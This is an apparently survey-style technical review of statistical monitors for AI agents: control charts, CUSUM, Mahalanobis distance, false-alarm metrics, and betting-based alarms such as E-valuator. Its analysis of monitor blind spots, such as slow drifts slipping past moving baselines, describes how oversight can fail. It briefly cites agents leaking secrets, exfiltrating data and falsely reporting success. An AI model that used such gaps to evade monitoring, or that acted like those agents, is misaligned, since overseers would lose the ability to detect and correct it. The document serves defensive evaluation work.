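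The researchers summarised the whole group's behaviour as one number per time step and charted it with limits at two and three standard deviations. With a baseline fixed from steps 100 to 300, the agents' ordinary learning set off repeated alarms. With a moving baseline of the latest 200 steps, the number stayed mostly within the limits. The researchers calculated each step's position using data from the whole simulation, including later steps, so this was not a live test. That does not change the basic point that a fixed baseline can trigger alarms when agents are learning normally.

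They also prove that if a measurement shifts once and stays at its new level, a monitor with a moving window of w readings is more likely than usual to raise an alarm only during the next w readings. After that, the window contains only shifted readings, and the alarm rate returns to its earlier level. A CUSUM does not solve this, because its inputs are deviations from the same moving baseline. It keeps the evidence it collected while the shift was entering the window, but a slow enough shift adds almost nothing at any step. A CUSUM with a fixed baseline would detect the slow shift, but it would also raise alarms about legitimate learning.

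Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both ignore legitimate changes and catch every slow, harmful change. They have not proved this for monitors in general, but it is plausible for any monitor that uses only the readings, because such a monitor cannot distinguish a harmless change from a harmful one if both produce the same readings.

A person has to judge whether a change in the agent's behavior is legitimate, using information the monitor doesn't have. A company can keep a fixed baseline and replace it only after someone has checked that the change was legitimate, for instance when it switches to a new model. It could also run a fixed and an adaptive baseline together. If only the fixed one raises an alarm, that would suggest a gradual change, and someone could review recent runs to see whether it was harmless. These checks take staff time, and agents that learn continuously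 may need more of it than a company is willing to give.

### Several measurements at once

The methods so far look at one measurement at a time and can miss an odd combination of ordinary readings. The Mahalanobis distance, named after the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis, measures how far a whole set of readings is from its usual average, allowing for how the measurements normally vary together:

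D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of readings, μ the list of their averages, and Σ the covariance matrix, a table of how much each measurement varies and how it varies with each of the others. For two z-scores with correlation r, the formula reduces to

D² = (z₁² − 2r z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

Suppose the two measurements are the length of an agent's output and the time the step took, with a correlation of 0.8 because longer texts usually take longer to write. If both readings are 2 standard deviations above average, then D² = (4 − 6.4 + 4)/0.36 = 4.4. If the length is 2 standard deviations above average and the time is 2 below, then D² = (4 + 6.4 + 4)/0.36 = 40. No individual reading breaks a three-sigma limit in either case, but an unusually long text produced in unusually little time is very strange, and might mean that the agent pasted in a stored file, such as the raw customer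 emails.

Monitors generally set the limit on D² using the chi-square distribution, which D² follows if the readings are normally distributed and their averages and covariances are known. With two measurements, the chance that D² exceeds a value x in normal operation is e^(−x/2), so 1% of normal steps exceed a limit of 9.2. A D² of 4.4 or more occurs in about 11% of normal steps, and a D² of 40 or more in about two per billion.

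The limit on D² rises with the number of measurements, which can hide a fault that affects only one of them. For fifteen measurements, the 1% limit is 30.6, and D² averages 15 in normal operation. If one measurement that is uncorrelated with the others shifts by three standard deviations, D² rises by 9 on average, to 24, which is still below the limit. A static threshold on that measurement would catch the shift about half the time. D² also does not show which measurement caused an alarm, so an investigator has to check each one separately.

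Estimating the covariance matrix takes a lot of data. The matrix has 120 different entries for fifteen measurements and 946 for the 43 in Dubey's basic monitor. If there are no more reference records than measurements, the estimated matrix has no inverse and the monitor cannot compute D². With slightly more records it can, but the distances come out much too large. With 30 records and fifteen measurements, nearly half of all normal steps would exceed the chi-square limit of 30.6. Hotelling's T² distribution, which accounts for the matrix being estimated, gives a 1% limit of about 106 in this case. That limit brings false alarms back to 1%, but the monitor then misses all but very large deviations. With 500 records the limit would be about 32, and the difference from the chi-square limit would hardly matter.

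Near-duplicate measurements can inflate the distance even with plenty of data. Token count and text length, for example, might have a correlation of 0.99. If one is half a standard deviation above average and the other half below, D² is 50, though the cause may be a harmless step with many short words. The simplest solution is to drop one of the two measurements. Another is to shrink the estimated correlations towards zero, which makes the distance less sensitive to small mismatches.

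Like a static threshold, the Mahalanobis distance uses only the current step's measurements, so it is slow to detect small lasting shifts. Suppose it tracks two uncorrelated measurements, with the limit set so that one normal step in 370 triggers an alarm. If one measurement shifts by one standard deviation, the alarm takes about 67 steps on average. A static threshold on that measurement alone would take 44 steps, and a CUSUM about 10.

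*Multivariate Statistical Process Control Charts* (Bersimis, Psarakis and Panaretos) reviews charts that combine smoothing or summing over time with a distance measure, including multivariate versions of the EWMA and the CUSUM. The EWMA version smooths every measurement, then computes the distance of the smoothed readings from a fixed target. With λ = 0.25, smoothing divides the covariances by seven, so a lasting shift that added 1 to the squared distance adds 7 once the averages have settled. Smoothing helps only if the target is fixed. If a monitor first subtracts a moving baseline from the readings, most of a slow drift is removed before the distance is computed.

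### Where agent logs break the assumptions

The average run lengths and the chi-square limit depend on three assumptions that do not hold for agent logs: the readings are independent, the baseline is known, and the scores are roughly normal.

An agent reads its own earlier steps before taking the next one, so successive steps are not independent. Xie describes a deployed system as a process in which even the prompts can depend on earlier answers. This dependence affects charts with memory most. Suppose neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further step. High readings then tend to cluster, and the standard deviation of the EWMA with λ = 0.25 is about 1.5 times what its formula assumes. In normal operation, the EWMA would be outside its limits about 4% of the time instead of 0.3%. A static threshold would have its usual rate of false alarms, but they would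 come in clusters.

Xu and colleagues cite a proof that CUSUM-type detectors can still find a shift in the average when readings are moderately dependent. This is reassuring for their own use, where the change is large compared with the noise, but the proof does not establish how often a given limit produces false alarms. Helm and colleagues likewise assume independent readings in their proofs, and acknowledge that neither real systems nor their own simulation meets that assumption.

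The baseline is always an estimate, and small errors in it can make false alarms much more frequent. Lucas and Saccucci's figures show that if the true average is a quarter of a standard deviation away from the baseline, the CUSUM raises a false alarm every 139 readings on average instead of every 465. A baseline averaged from 16 independent readings is typically off by that much. Rath's index takes its baseline from the first 20 interactions, which would be only slightly more accurate.

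Errors in the standard deviation have a similar effect. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* examines the usual recommendation for factories, to estimate it from 25 groups of four or five readings. One estimate in ten is then more than 10% too low. With an estimate exactly 10% too low, a three-sigma limit is really at 2.7 sigma and produces a false alarm every 144 readings instead of every 370. The chapter's solution is to widen the limits, which delays real alarms only slightly. In its example with 100 reference readings, the limits of an EWMA with λ = 0.2 have to go from 2.94 to 3.38 standard deviations to be 90% sure of at least 465 readings between false alarms. The problem is harder for agents when a company keeps a separate baseline for each kind of task, as Wang and colleagues propose, because it has fewer records for each.

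Many telemetry readings are also far from normally distributed. Latencies, for example, cannot be negative but can be very long. If they follow an exponential distribution, a simple model for waiting times, the standard deviation equals the average, so the three-sigma limit is four times the average. About 1.8% of ordinary readings exceed that limit, which means a false alarm about every 55 readings. Taking logarithms often brings such data closer to a normal distribution. This does not work for error flags, which need a CUSUM based on the usual error rate. It also does not work for a measurement that mixes different kinds of step, such as the length of a database query and the length of an email, because each kind needs its own baseline.

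## How detection speed and false alarms are measured

Agent logs break the assumptions behind the textbook formulas, so nobody can calculate a monitor's real false-alarm rate or speed from its settings alone. Someone has to run it on records in which they know what went wrong and when, then count the alarms. They can count in several ways:

| Measure | Definition | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
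| Average run length without a change | expected readings before an alarm in normal operation | How long does the monitor stay quiet? |
| Average run length with a change | expected readings before an alarm if the change is there from the first reading | How fast is the alarm if the agent starts off course? |
| Detection delay | steps or seconds from onset to the first alarm after it | How long does a fault go unnoticed? |
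| False-alarm rate per step | share of normal steps that set off an alarm | How many alerts will staff have to check? |
| False-alarm rate per run | share of normal runs with at least one alarm | How many healthy runs would the company interrupt? |
| Detection rate | share of faults that set off an alarm | How many faults does the monitor catch? |
| Precision | share of alarms that are correct | How likely is it that this alarm is real? |
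| Lead time | steps or seconds from alarm to harm | Is there time to act? |
| AUROC | chance that a random bad run scores above a random good one | How well does the score separate bad runs from good ones? |

### Average run length and delay

Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* that the average run length in normal operation is one divided by the false-alarm rate per reading. For a three-sigma threshold, this average is 370 readings, but the first false alarm can come much sooner. If each reading has the same independent chance of a false alarm, run lengths follow a geometric distribution, like the number of rolls it takes to get a six. Half of the first false alarms then come within 256 readings, and 13% within the first 50.

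Dependence between steps can shorten the average run length, but *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) proves a lower bound. If each step has a false-alarm rate of at most α, the average run length is at least 1/(2α) + 1/2, however the steps depend on each other. For α = 1%, the bound is 50.5 steps, about half of what independent steps would give.

The average is also awkward to use because agents' runs end. *Monitoring the Ratio of two Normal Variables using EWMA Type Control Charts* (2026) handles this in short factory runs by counting a run of I inspections without an alarm as I + 1. For the four-step feedback run, this gives an average of 4.90 with a false-alarm rate of 1% per step and 4.97 with a rate of 0.27%. The false-alarm rates per run, 3.9% and 1.1%, show the difference much more clearly.

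For real changes, the average run length is calculated as if the change were present from the start. If an agent goes wrong at step 30, detection delay is the better measure, because the readings from the first 29 steps affect how soon the chart signals. Xie and colleagues describe Pollak's measure of delay, which is less pessimistic than Lorden's because it averages over the readings before the change and takes the worst case only over when the change begins.

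A detection delay means little without the false-alarm rate at the same setting. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the average of a simulated series rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after the 500th reading. A CUSUM with a limit of 2 raises the alarm 60 readings later. Lowering the limit to 1 would shorten the delay, but it also produces a false alarm at the 112th reading.

### From steps to runs

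Suppose a monitor has a false-alarm rate of 1% per step, and a normal run has 50 independent steps. The run passes without an alarm only if all 50 steps do, so

false-alarm rate per run = 1 − (1 − 0.01)^50 ≈ 39%

To get the rate down to 5% per run, the monitor would need a rate of about 0.1% per step.

Real alarms tend to cluster, so the formula, which assumes they are independent, overestimates how many runs will have a false alarm. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) had one agent press another to reveal a secret while a monitor read the second agent's internal activations before each model call. The alarm threshold was set so that 5% of calls in harmless runs would exceed it. Runs in which the agent was pressed but never revealed the secret had a median of 23 scored calls. Independent alarms would have flagged about 69% of these runs, but the monitor flagged 59%.

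If an alarm stops the agent, the limit has to be based on whole runs. One way is to set it so that the highest score exceeds the limit in 5% of normal runs. This can lower the detection rate. At the limit based on calls, Raghav's monitor caught 82% of the leaking calls. At a limit that stopped only about 5% of the runs where the agent did not leak, it caught 26% of the leaking runs in time.

Papers also define "false-alarm rate" differently. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the share of safe sequences that set off an alarm. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) counts false alarms per unit of time. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) divides false alarms by all alarms, leaving out repeats.

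Different definitions of the false-alarm rate can give very different numbers. Suppose a monitor watches 1,000 runs of 50 steps each, and ten of the runs are bad. It raises one alarm in each of nine bad runs and ten normal runs. Its false-alarm rate is about 1% as a share of normal runs, about 0.02% as a share of normal steps, and about 53% as a share of all alarms.

### Repeated tests on data that has not changed

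False alarms also add up for monitors that compare a batch of records with reference data once a day. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of such monitoring using US census records with 14 columns. In one experiment, every batch came from the reference distribution, so every alarm was false.

One of the detectors was the population stability index, which is common in credit scoring. It sorts the values into bins, ten in this case, and adds up over all bins

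(new share − reference share) × ln(new share / reference share)

With the usual limit of 0.2, the index raised an alarm on all 30 days when batches had 50 records. The number of days with an alarm fell to 29 with 100 records, 12.2 with 150 and 1.6 with 200. These figures are averages of five repetitions.

Small batches cause alarms because the share of their records in each bin varies by chance. With ten bins and a large reference set, the index averages about 9/n by chance alone for a batch of n records. This average is 0.18 at 50 records, just under the limit, and 0.045 at 200. If any of the 14 columns can set off the alarm, an alarm is almost certain every day at 50 records. But the same approximation predicts only about 7 alarm days at 100 records, compared with Singh's 29, so something else must have contributed, perhaps bins with very few records.

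Singh also tried a Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed false-alarm rate by the number of tests. According to the text and a chart, this substantially reduced false alarms for three other detectors: the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, maximum mean discrepancy and least-squares density difference. But in the appendix tables, the counts and standard deviations are identical with and without the correction for all three detectors at all ten batch sizes. The appendix also gives the corrected level as 0.007, although 0.05/14 is 0.0036. It has no corrected results for data with drift, so no figures support the reported loss of sensitivity either.

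The supposedly uncorrected counts for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test also look too low. Fourteen independent tests at the 5% level would raise an alarm on about 15 of 30 days, but the tables show at most 0.4 days. Perhaps the software applied a correction in both versions. Singh's study therefore gives no evidence about the effect of a Bonferroni correction. Its result for small batches is more useful, since a company may run a given task only 50 times a day, but Singh did not test any agent logs.

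### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate monitor can be wrong most of the time if faults are rare. Suppose 10 steps in 10,000 are bad, and a monitor catches 95% of bad steps with a false-alarm rate of 1% per step. On average it raises 9.5 correct alarms and 0.01 × 9,990 = 99.9 false ones. Its precision is 9.5/109.4, or about 9%. The general formula is

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of steps that are bad, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The same formula works for runs. Catching every bad step would raise the precision in this example only from 8.7% to 9.1%. To make half of the alarms correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

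Most tests of agent monitors contain far more bad runs than a company would expect. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviewed eleven evaluations, in which attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 87% of the runs were failures, and precision was 97% or higher. The paper calculates that a detector with a 10% false-alarm rate would have a precision of 25% if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% did.

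A monitor in *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) had a precision of 85.9% on programming runs, only 1.02 times the share of runs that failed. About 84% of the runs failed, so an alarm on every run would have been almost as precise.

Precision also depends on the mix of normal runs. If 2% of runs were attacks, one of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors would have a precision of 7.6%. That would rise to 11.7% if all the normal runs were ordinary ones, and fall to 3.9% if they were all "hard negatives", harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks.

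Low precision can still be acceptable if a false alarm costs little compared with the harm. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, derive a break-even false-alarm rate for robots. A simplified version is

f = π/(1 − π) × d × (saving per caught fault / cost per false alarm)

If 1% of runs go wrong, the monitor catches 80% of them, and each catch saves 20 times what a false alarm costs, the company breaks even with false alarms on about 16% of normal runs. At that rate, only one alarm in 21 would be correct. In the robot simulations, an alarm made the robot stop and start again. Stopping a failed attempt early saved only a little time, so even a detector that caught every failure immediately would break even at a false-alarm rate of just 2.0% to 3.3%.

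### ROC curves and AUROC

Detection and false-alarm rates both depend on the alarm limit. Suppose two bad runs have scores of 7 and 4, and three good runs have scores of 5, 2 and 1. A limit of 6 catches one of the two bad runs without a false alarm. A limit of 3 catches both, but also flags one of the three good runs. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible limit.

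The AUROC is the area under this curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad run scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half. In the example, the bad run has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

The AUROC is useful for comparing scores before anyone has chosen a limit. It does not depend on how rare bad runs are, so it cannot show whether the alarms will be usable. The detector with a precision of 7.6% had a seemingly good AUROC of 0.879, but it would raise 12 false alarms for every correct one. The AUROC also covers the whole curve, including false-alarm rates that no company would accept.

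A good AUROC also does not show that a particular threshold will keep working. Abbasi and colleagues tested the same detector on areas of work, such as banking or medicine, that they had left out of its training. Its AUROC was still 0.74 to 0.86, but at the threshold set in training, its false-alarm rate was 50% to 72%, compared with 12% to 32% when training had included that area.

AUROC also doesn't reflect timing if each run gets one score, because an alarm at the first step counts the same as one at the last. Long runs also have more chances to reach a high score, which can raise or lower the AUROC for reasons unrelated to the fault.

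### Average delays that leave out missed faults

Researchers usually average detection delay only over the faults that a detector caught, since a missed fault has no delay. This can make a poor detector look fast. Suppose ten runs go wrong, five in obvious ways and five in subtle ways. Detector A catches the obvious faults after 2 steps and the subtle ones after 20, an average of 11. Detector B catches the obvious faults after 3 steps and misses the subtle ones, so its average is 3, even though it did worse than A on every fault.

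One solution is to count each missed fault as a delay lasting from onset to the end of the run. If each run continued for 30 steps after onset, B's average delay would be 16.5 steps. Reporting the share of missed faults next to the delay is simpler and clearer.

Real comparisons have the same problem. Iovine and colleagues tested detectors that monitor a classifier's errors. With one classifier, the detector DDM had the shortest average delay, 358 readings, but missed 80% of the changes. ADWIN averaged 405 readings and missed 30%. Schirmer and colleagues found that a more complex type of monitor caught more wrong answers to maths problems than a simple threshold did, but caught them later. Part of the difference in delay could come from hard cases that the threshold missed.

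A detector can also look fast because it raises alarms often. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained two agents in a simulated game and changed the goal after 20,000 episodes. The fastest detector raised an alarm 104 episodes later on average, but it had raised 298 alarms before the change, about one every 67 episodes. If alarms came at random at that rate, the first one after the change would come about 67 episodes later on average, so the short delay is not evidence that the detector detected the change.

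The paper's own detector took 251 episodes to detect the change, after raising about 11 false alarms, or roughly one every 1,900 episodes. At that rate, its short delay is much less likely to be due to chance. A third detector raised no false alarms but detected the change in only one of three runs, after 18,424 episodes.

Iovine and colleagues count an alarm as a detection only if it comes within a fixed window after a fault begins, to limit lucky hits. Further alarms in the same window count as repeats, and alarms outside any window count as false. The window needs to be short because, with a 50-step window, a monitor that goes off at random on 1% of steps would "detect" 39% of all faults.

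### Lead time before harm

In the feedback run, an alarm at step 3 has a lead time of one step. An alarm at step 4 has no lead time, so it prevents the leak only if the monitor checks the email before the agent sends it.

An alarm can also come too early to be a real detection. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) used a test set of 108 model-written runs in which a coding agent did something harmful, such as stealing data, and 108 clean runs. The researchers marked the first harmful step in each harmful run. Their main measure is the share of detected harmful runs in which the first alarm came at that step or up to three steps later.

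An LLM judge scored 89% on this measure. A set of 847 text patterns scored 23%, about the same as the 24% expected from alarms at random steps. The patterns flagged 86% of the bad runs, but they also flagged 78% of the clean runs. In the bad runs, their first alarm came an average of five steps before the agent did anything wrong, so measuring only the time between alarm and harm would have counted these alarms as early warnings.

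This measure leaves out missed runs. Multiplying it by the detection rate gives the share of all bad runs caught in time, which was about 85% for the judge and 20% for the patterns. Three steps may still be too long for some tasks, including the feedback run.

### Comparing detectors at the same false-alarm rate

A fair comparison gives every detector the same false-alarm budget, such as 5% of normal runs. The tester adjusts each detector on one set of normal runs until it meets the budget, then keeps those settings while measuring detection rates and delays on different runs. The tester should also remeasure the false-alarm rate on the new runs, because it may have changed. When Raghav used the monitor's training runs to set an alarm threshold meant to flag about 5% of runs, the monitor flagged 29% of the test runs in which the agent never gave in.

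The budget can also be the number of runs that staff have time to review. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared two ways of finding runs in which an agent wrongly reported success. When each could flag 10% of runs, a small classifier found 72% of these runs and the best LLM judge found 13%. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms.

Many comparisons use each detector's default settings. Cerqueira and colleagues tested 14 detectors on seven datasets, tuning each one on six and testing it on the seventh. Most detectors did better with tuning than with their default settings, so a ranking at default settings partly reflects how well those settings happen to suit the data.

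Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, compared detectors both ways on four kinds of simulated data, with ten repetitions each. Three kinds had a change halfway through 20,000 readings, and the fourth had none. In one of the three, called SEA, the threshold that determines the correct label shifted. The first four detectors in the table monitor a classifier's errors, and the "two-axis" monitor is Oda's own method.

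| Detector | False alarms, default | Missed changes, default | Delay when detected, default | Tuned to no false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 18% | 60% on SEA | 56–5,320 readings | still misses 60% on SEA |
| DDM | 65% | 5% | 21–660 | no setting achieves this |
| EDDM | 100% | not given | not given | no setting achieves this |
| Page–Hinkley | 13% | 5% | 90–690 | misses every SEA change |
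| Two-axis | 0% | 0% | 500–1,650 | needs no tuning |

At default settings, DDM and Page–Hinkley (a relative of CUSUM) look much faster than Oda's monitor. When no false alarms are allowed, DDM no longer qualifies and Page–Hinkley misses every SEA change. Oda's monitor is slower but is the only one with no false alarms and no misses.

This result calls for caution because Oda designed both the winning method and the test, and reports delays only for detected changes. The method also needs correct labels for recent data. When labels arrived 1,000 readings late, it detected changes in the labelling rule 1,000 readings later. Deployed agents often have no such labels, and Oda's test included no agent logs.

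A limit of zero false alarms is also loose when there are few runs. Oda notes that zero false alarms in 40 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%, so two detectors that both meet the limit may have quite different rates. In the same study, Oda adjusted another detector, WATCH, until it raised no false alarms on one set of unchanged data, but it then raised alarms on two of five new sets. To be 95% confident that a monitor's false-alarm rate is below 1% of runs, a tester would need about 300 normal runs without an alarm.

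## Alarms with a guaranteed false-alarm rate

Testing a finished monitor on hundreds of normal runs gives an estimate of its false-alarm rate. Some monitors instead have a proven upper limit on that rate. The limit applies to a whole run, however long it is and however often the monitor checks it.

### Why checking after every step breaks an ordinary test

An ordinary significance test allows for one look at the data. Suppose a monitor adds up the z-scores of the n steps so far and tests at the 5% level whether their average differs from 0:

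alarm if |sum of z-scores| / √n > 1.96

If the monitor checks once, at a step chosen in advance, 5% of normal runs set off an alarm. If it checks after every step, each check is another chance for a false alarm. With independent, normally distributed readings, the share of normal runs with a false alarm is 14% after 5 steps, 19% after 10 and 32% after 50. This share approaches 100% as runs get longer.

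A Bonferroni correction would solve this, but it requires knowing the maximum run length in advance. It is also stricter than necessary, because the average after 30 steps is nearly the same as the average after 29.

Oda reports that, in borderline cases, a monitor that repeated its test on every new block of data reached a verdict in 63% of runs. The verdicts were split almost evenly between two opposite responses, so they were little better than chance.

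### Betting against normal operation

The remedy works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets before each step that something is wrong with the agent. The odds are set so that the gambler cannot expect to gain while the agent works normally. Growth in the gambler's money is therefore evidence that the agent is not working normally.

For example, suppose that 5% of an agent's tool calls normally fail, and the gambler bets that the rate has risen to 25%. The money is multiplied by the likelihood ratio of each result, which is 0.25/0.05 = 5 for a failed call and 0.75/0.95 = 0.79 for a successful one. In normal operation the expected factor is 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 0.79 = 1, so on average the gambler neither gains nor loses. One run might go like this:

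| Step | Tool call | Factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | succeeds | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 2 | fails | 5 | 3.9 |
| 3 | succeeds | 0.79 | 3.1 |
| 4 | succeeds | 0.79 | 2.5 |
| 5 | fails | 5 | 12.3 |
| 6 | fails | 5 | 61.5 |

The alarm limit comes from a result that the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. Ville's inequality states that in normal operation

chance that the score ever reaches 1/α ≤ α

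For a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, the limit is 20, so this run sets off an alarm at step 6. The inequality holds because, on normal runs, a gambler who stops on reaching 20 still has at most 1 on average. If more than 5% of normal runs reached 20, those runs alone would bring the average above 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible.

An e-value is a quantity that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 in normal operation. A test martingale is a score, like the one in the table, that starts at 1 and whose expected next value always equals its current value. An e-process is a broader kind of score, whose expected value is at most 1 whatever rule someone uses to decide when to stop.

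Ville's inequality does not require independent steps, which is an advantage with agents. In the example, the guarantee holds as long as the chance of a failed call, given everything that has happened so far in the run, never exceeds 5%. But that condition can fail. If a tool is down, a retry will probably fail as well, and two failures in a row at the start of a run are enough to raise an alarm. A small error in the reference rate also compounds. If 6% of calls normally fail instead of 5%, the expected factor is 1.04 per step, and the expected score after 50 steps is about 8 instead of 1.

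The guarantee also slows detection somewhat. Oda reports a 20% longer delay with a betting score than with repeated testing, although a figure caption in the same paper gives a delay ratio of 1.8 to 2.6 for clear changes.

### How E-valuator works

For most measurements, nobody knows in advance how failing runs differ from successful ones, so the odds have to come from data. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) estimates them from past runs with known outcomes. The method requires a verifier, which is any program that scores the agent's progress after each step, such as an LLM judge that estimates the probability of success.

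Stopping every run whose estimated probability of success is very low does not control the false-alarm rate, even if the verifier's probabilities are correct. In an example from the paper, scaled here to 100,000 runs, the verifier gives 99,000 runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1,000 a 50% chance. About 495 runs in the first group and 500 in the second succeed. A rule that stops every run with a chance below 1% would stop 495 of the 995 successful runs, a false-alarm rate of about 50%.

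E-valuator sets its alarm in four steps:

1. Collect runs with the verifier's scores, label each run as a success or a failure, and split the runs at random into two halves.
2. On the first half, train a simple classifier for each step number. The classifier for step 3, for example, uses the first three scores to estimate g, the probability that the run will succeed.
3. Convert this probability into a likelihood ratio, M = (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π), where π is the share of all runs that succeed.
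4. On the second half, find the largest M that each successful run reached, and set the alarm limit near the top of these values.

Suppose 60% of runs succeed and the classifier gives a new run a 20% chance of success after step 3. Then M = 0.8/0.2 × 0.6/0.4 = 6, so scores like these are six times as common in failing runs as in successful ones.

If the ratios were exact, M would be a test martingale and 1/α would be a valid limit without step 4. In failing runs, the average logarithm of M would also grow faster than that of any other e-process. But the ratios are estimates, and Ville's inequality does not cover estimation error, so the guarantee comes from step 4.

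Step 4 uses two error levels. The first, α, is the permitted false-alarm rate. The second, δ, is the chance that the calibration runs happen to be unusually calm, so that the limit comes out too low. The number of successful runs in the second half must be at least

log(δ) / log(1 − α)

which is 59 if both levels are 5%. (An appendix of the paper prints this inequality the wrong way round.) To see where 59 comes from, consider the limit that exactly 5% of successful runs would exceed. The chance that all 59 calibration runs stay below it is 0.95^59 = 4.8%, so the largest M among them is a high enough limit with 95% confidence. With 58 runs the chance is 5.1%, and E-valuator sets an infinite limit and never raises an alarm.

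The overall false-alarm rate is at most α + δ, or 10% in this example. Sadhuka and colleagues set α to nine-tenths of the permitted rate and δ to one-tenth. For an overall rate of 5%, that requires 116 successful runs. If 60% of runs succeed, the company needs about 390 labelled runs in total, since half of them go to training the classifiers.

Step 4 works for any score, not just E-valuator's. A company could use it to set the limit for a CUSUM or a Mahalanobis distance on telemetry. The company would need at least 59 normal runs that it had not used to set the baseline, but no failed runs.

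### How E-valuator performed

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on six datasets of maths problems and general or medical questions. They used three agents: Aviary and OctoTools, which call tools, and Claude Sonnet 4, which reasoned step by step without them. The researchers calibrated E-valuator on 20% of the runs, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with 50 random splits. The average false-alarm rate stayed within the permitted level on every dataset.

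The verifiers were weak, with AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.70, so catching most failures required a high permitted rate. These are the results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, with a permitted rate of 40%:

| Method | Failing runs caught | False alarms (share of successful runs) |
|---|---|---|
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |
| Likelihood ratio with a limit based on Ville's inequality | 84% | 41% |
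| Verifier's score with a limit of 0.4 | 84% | 60% |
| Verifier's score with a limit from step 4 | 36% | 12% |

The last row is a fairer comparison than the third because it has the same guarantee as E-valuator. But its false-alarm rate was much further below the permitted 40%, so the difference between 78% and 36% partly reflects a stricter limit. As a rough correction, a monitor that chose at random between the two limits on the verifier's score could catch about 55% of failures with 31% false alarms. E-valuator's 78% is still clearly better, so the likelihood ratio does seem to help.

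On the MATH dataset, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 30%, E-valuator also stopped failing runs sooner, after 5.5 steps on average, while the other methods took at least 6.8. Many of these alarms came right after the first step. Such an early alarm probably means the problem was hard or the agent started badly, so it is weak evidence that the method can detect an agent that changes course halfway.

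The savings were modest. At one setting on MATH, stopping the flagged runs cut token use by 16% but also cut the share of problems solved from 57% to 49%, a loss of 14% of the correct answers.

Schirmer and colleagues tested E-valuator independently. It is more complex than a simple threshold, and it caught more wrong maths answers but caught them later. The version with a calibrated limit stayed within its permitted false-alarm rate, but the version that relied on Ville's inequality exceeded it for one of the two models, at permitted rates of 5% and 10%. This is expected when the ratios are only estimates.

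They also tried both methods on harmful text. E-valuator caught more in conversations where people tried to provoke a model into harmful replies, while the simple threshold caught more in a set of single replies. The threshold was faster on both. It also has a guarantee, because Schirmer and colleagues calibrate it on labelled examples in much the same way as step 4, and it can be set to limit missed failures instead of false alarms. The simple threshold looks like the better starting point for a company with a good verifier.

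### Betting on tool errors and repeated actions

A betting monitor can also work from telemetry without a verifier. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built one in *Learn then Bet* for a coding agent that used a small model, Ministral 3 8B, to fix software bugs. Their program searched 5,356 yes-or-no conditions on events such as tool errors, repeated actions and edits, and combined ten of them into seven rules. A step is flagged if any rule applies.

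Flagged steps were common even in successful runs. In 31 of the 34 successful training runs, the flagged share never rose above 68% from step 50 onwards. In 59 of the 146 failing runs, it never fell below 88%. The researchers set the reference level at 78%, halfway between these two figures, and bet that the share was higher. With their settings, each flagged step multiplies the score by 1.065 and each unflagged step by 0.77, so one unflagged step cancels about four flagged ones. The alarm limit is a score of 100, which takes at least 73 steps to reach, even if every step is flagged.

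On 120 new runs, the monitor stopped 29 of the 98 failures and 3 of the 22 successes, and it saved 34% of the tokens. The measured false-alarm rate was 14%, but with only 22 successful runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 35%. The measured rate is consistent with the theory, even though a limit of 100 may suggest a rate of 1%, because the 1% covers only bad luck in the betting. The full guarantee also allows for healthy runs with an unusually high share of flagged steps and for rules that fit the training runs too closely.

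*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) proposes a similar alarm for agents that search documents and call tools. The alarm uses a betting test based on how far the measured risk of each step or run exceeds a permitted level. As long as the risk stays acceptable, the chance of a false alarm is at most δ.

### Detecting a change in a continuing stream

A betting score that starts at step 1 is slow to detect a change that comes later. In the tool-call example, 20 successful calls in a row reduce the score to 0.009. It then takes six failures in a row to reach a limit of 100, compared with three at the start of a run. The CUSUM avoids this problem by resetting to 0.

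Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, extend that idea to betting scores by starting a new bet of 1 unit at every step. The monitor then either adds up all the bets or takes the largest. If L is the factor for the latest step, the two versions are

- sum: new score = L × (old score + 1)
- largest: new score = L × max(old score, 1)

After the same 20 successful calls, the sum is 3.7. The next two failures raise it to 24 and then 123, which is past the limit of 100. The version with the largest bet needs three failures. Shin and colleagues recommend the sum when both versions use the same limit, since it can never be slower.

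With a limit of 1/α, the average run length in normal operation is at least 1/α steps. The gambler pays in 1 unit per step and cannot expect to end up with more than the total paid in, so the expected score at the alarm is at most the expected number of steps before it. The score at the alarm is at least 1/α, so the expected number of steps is too.

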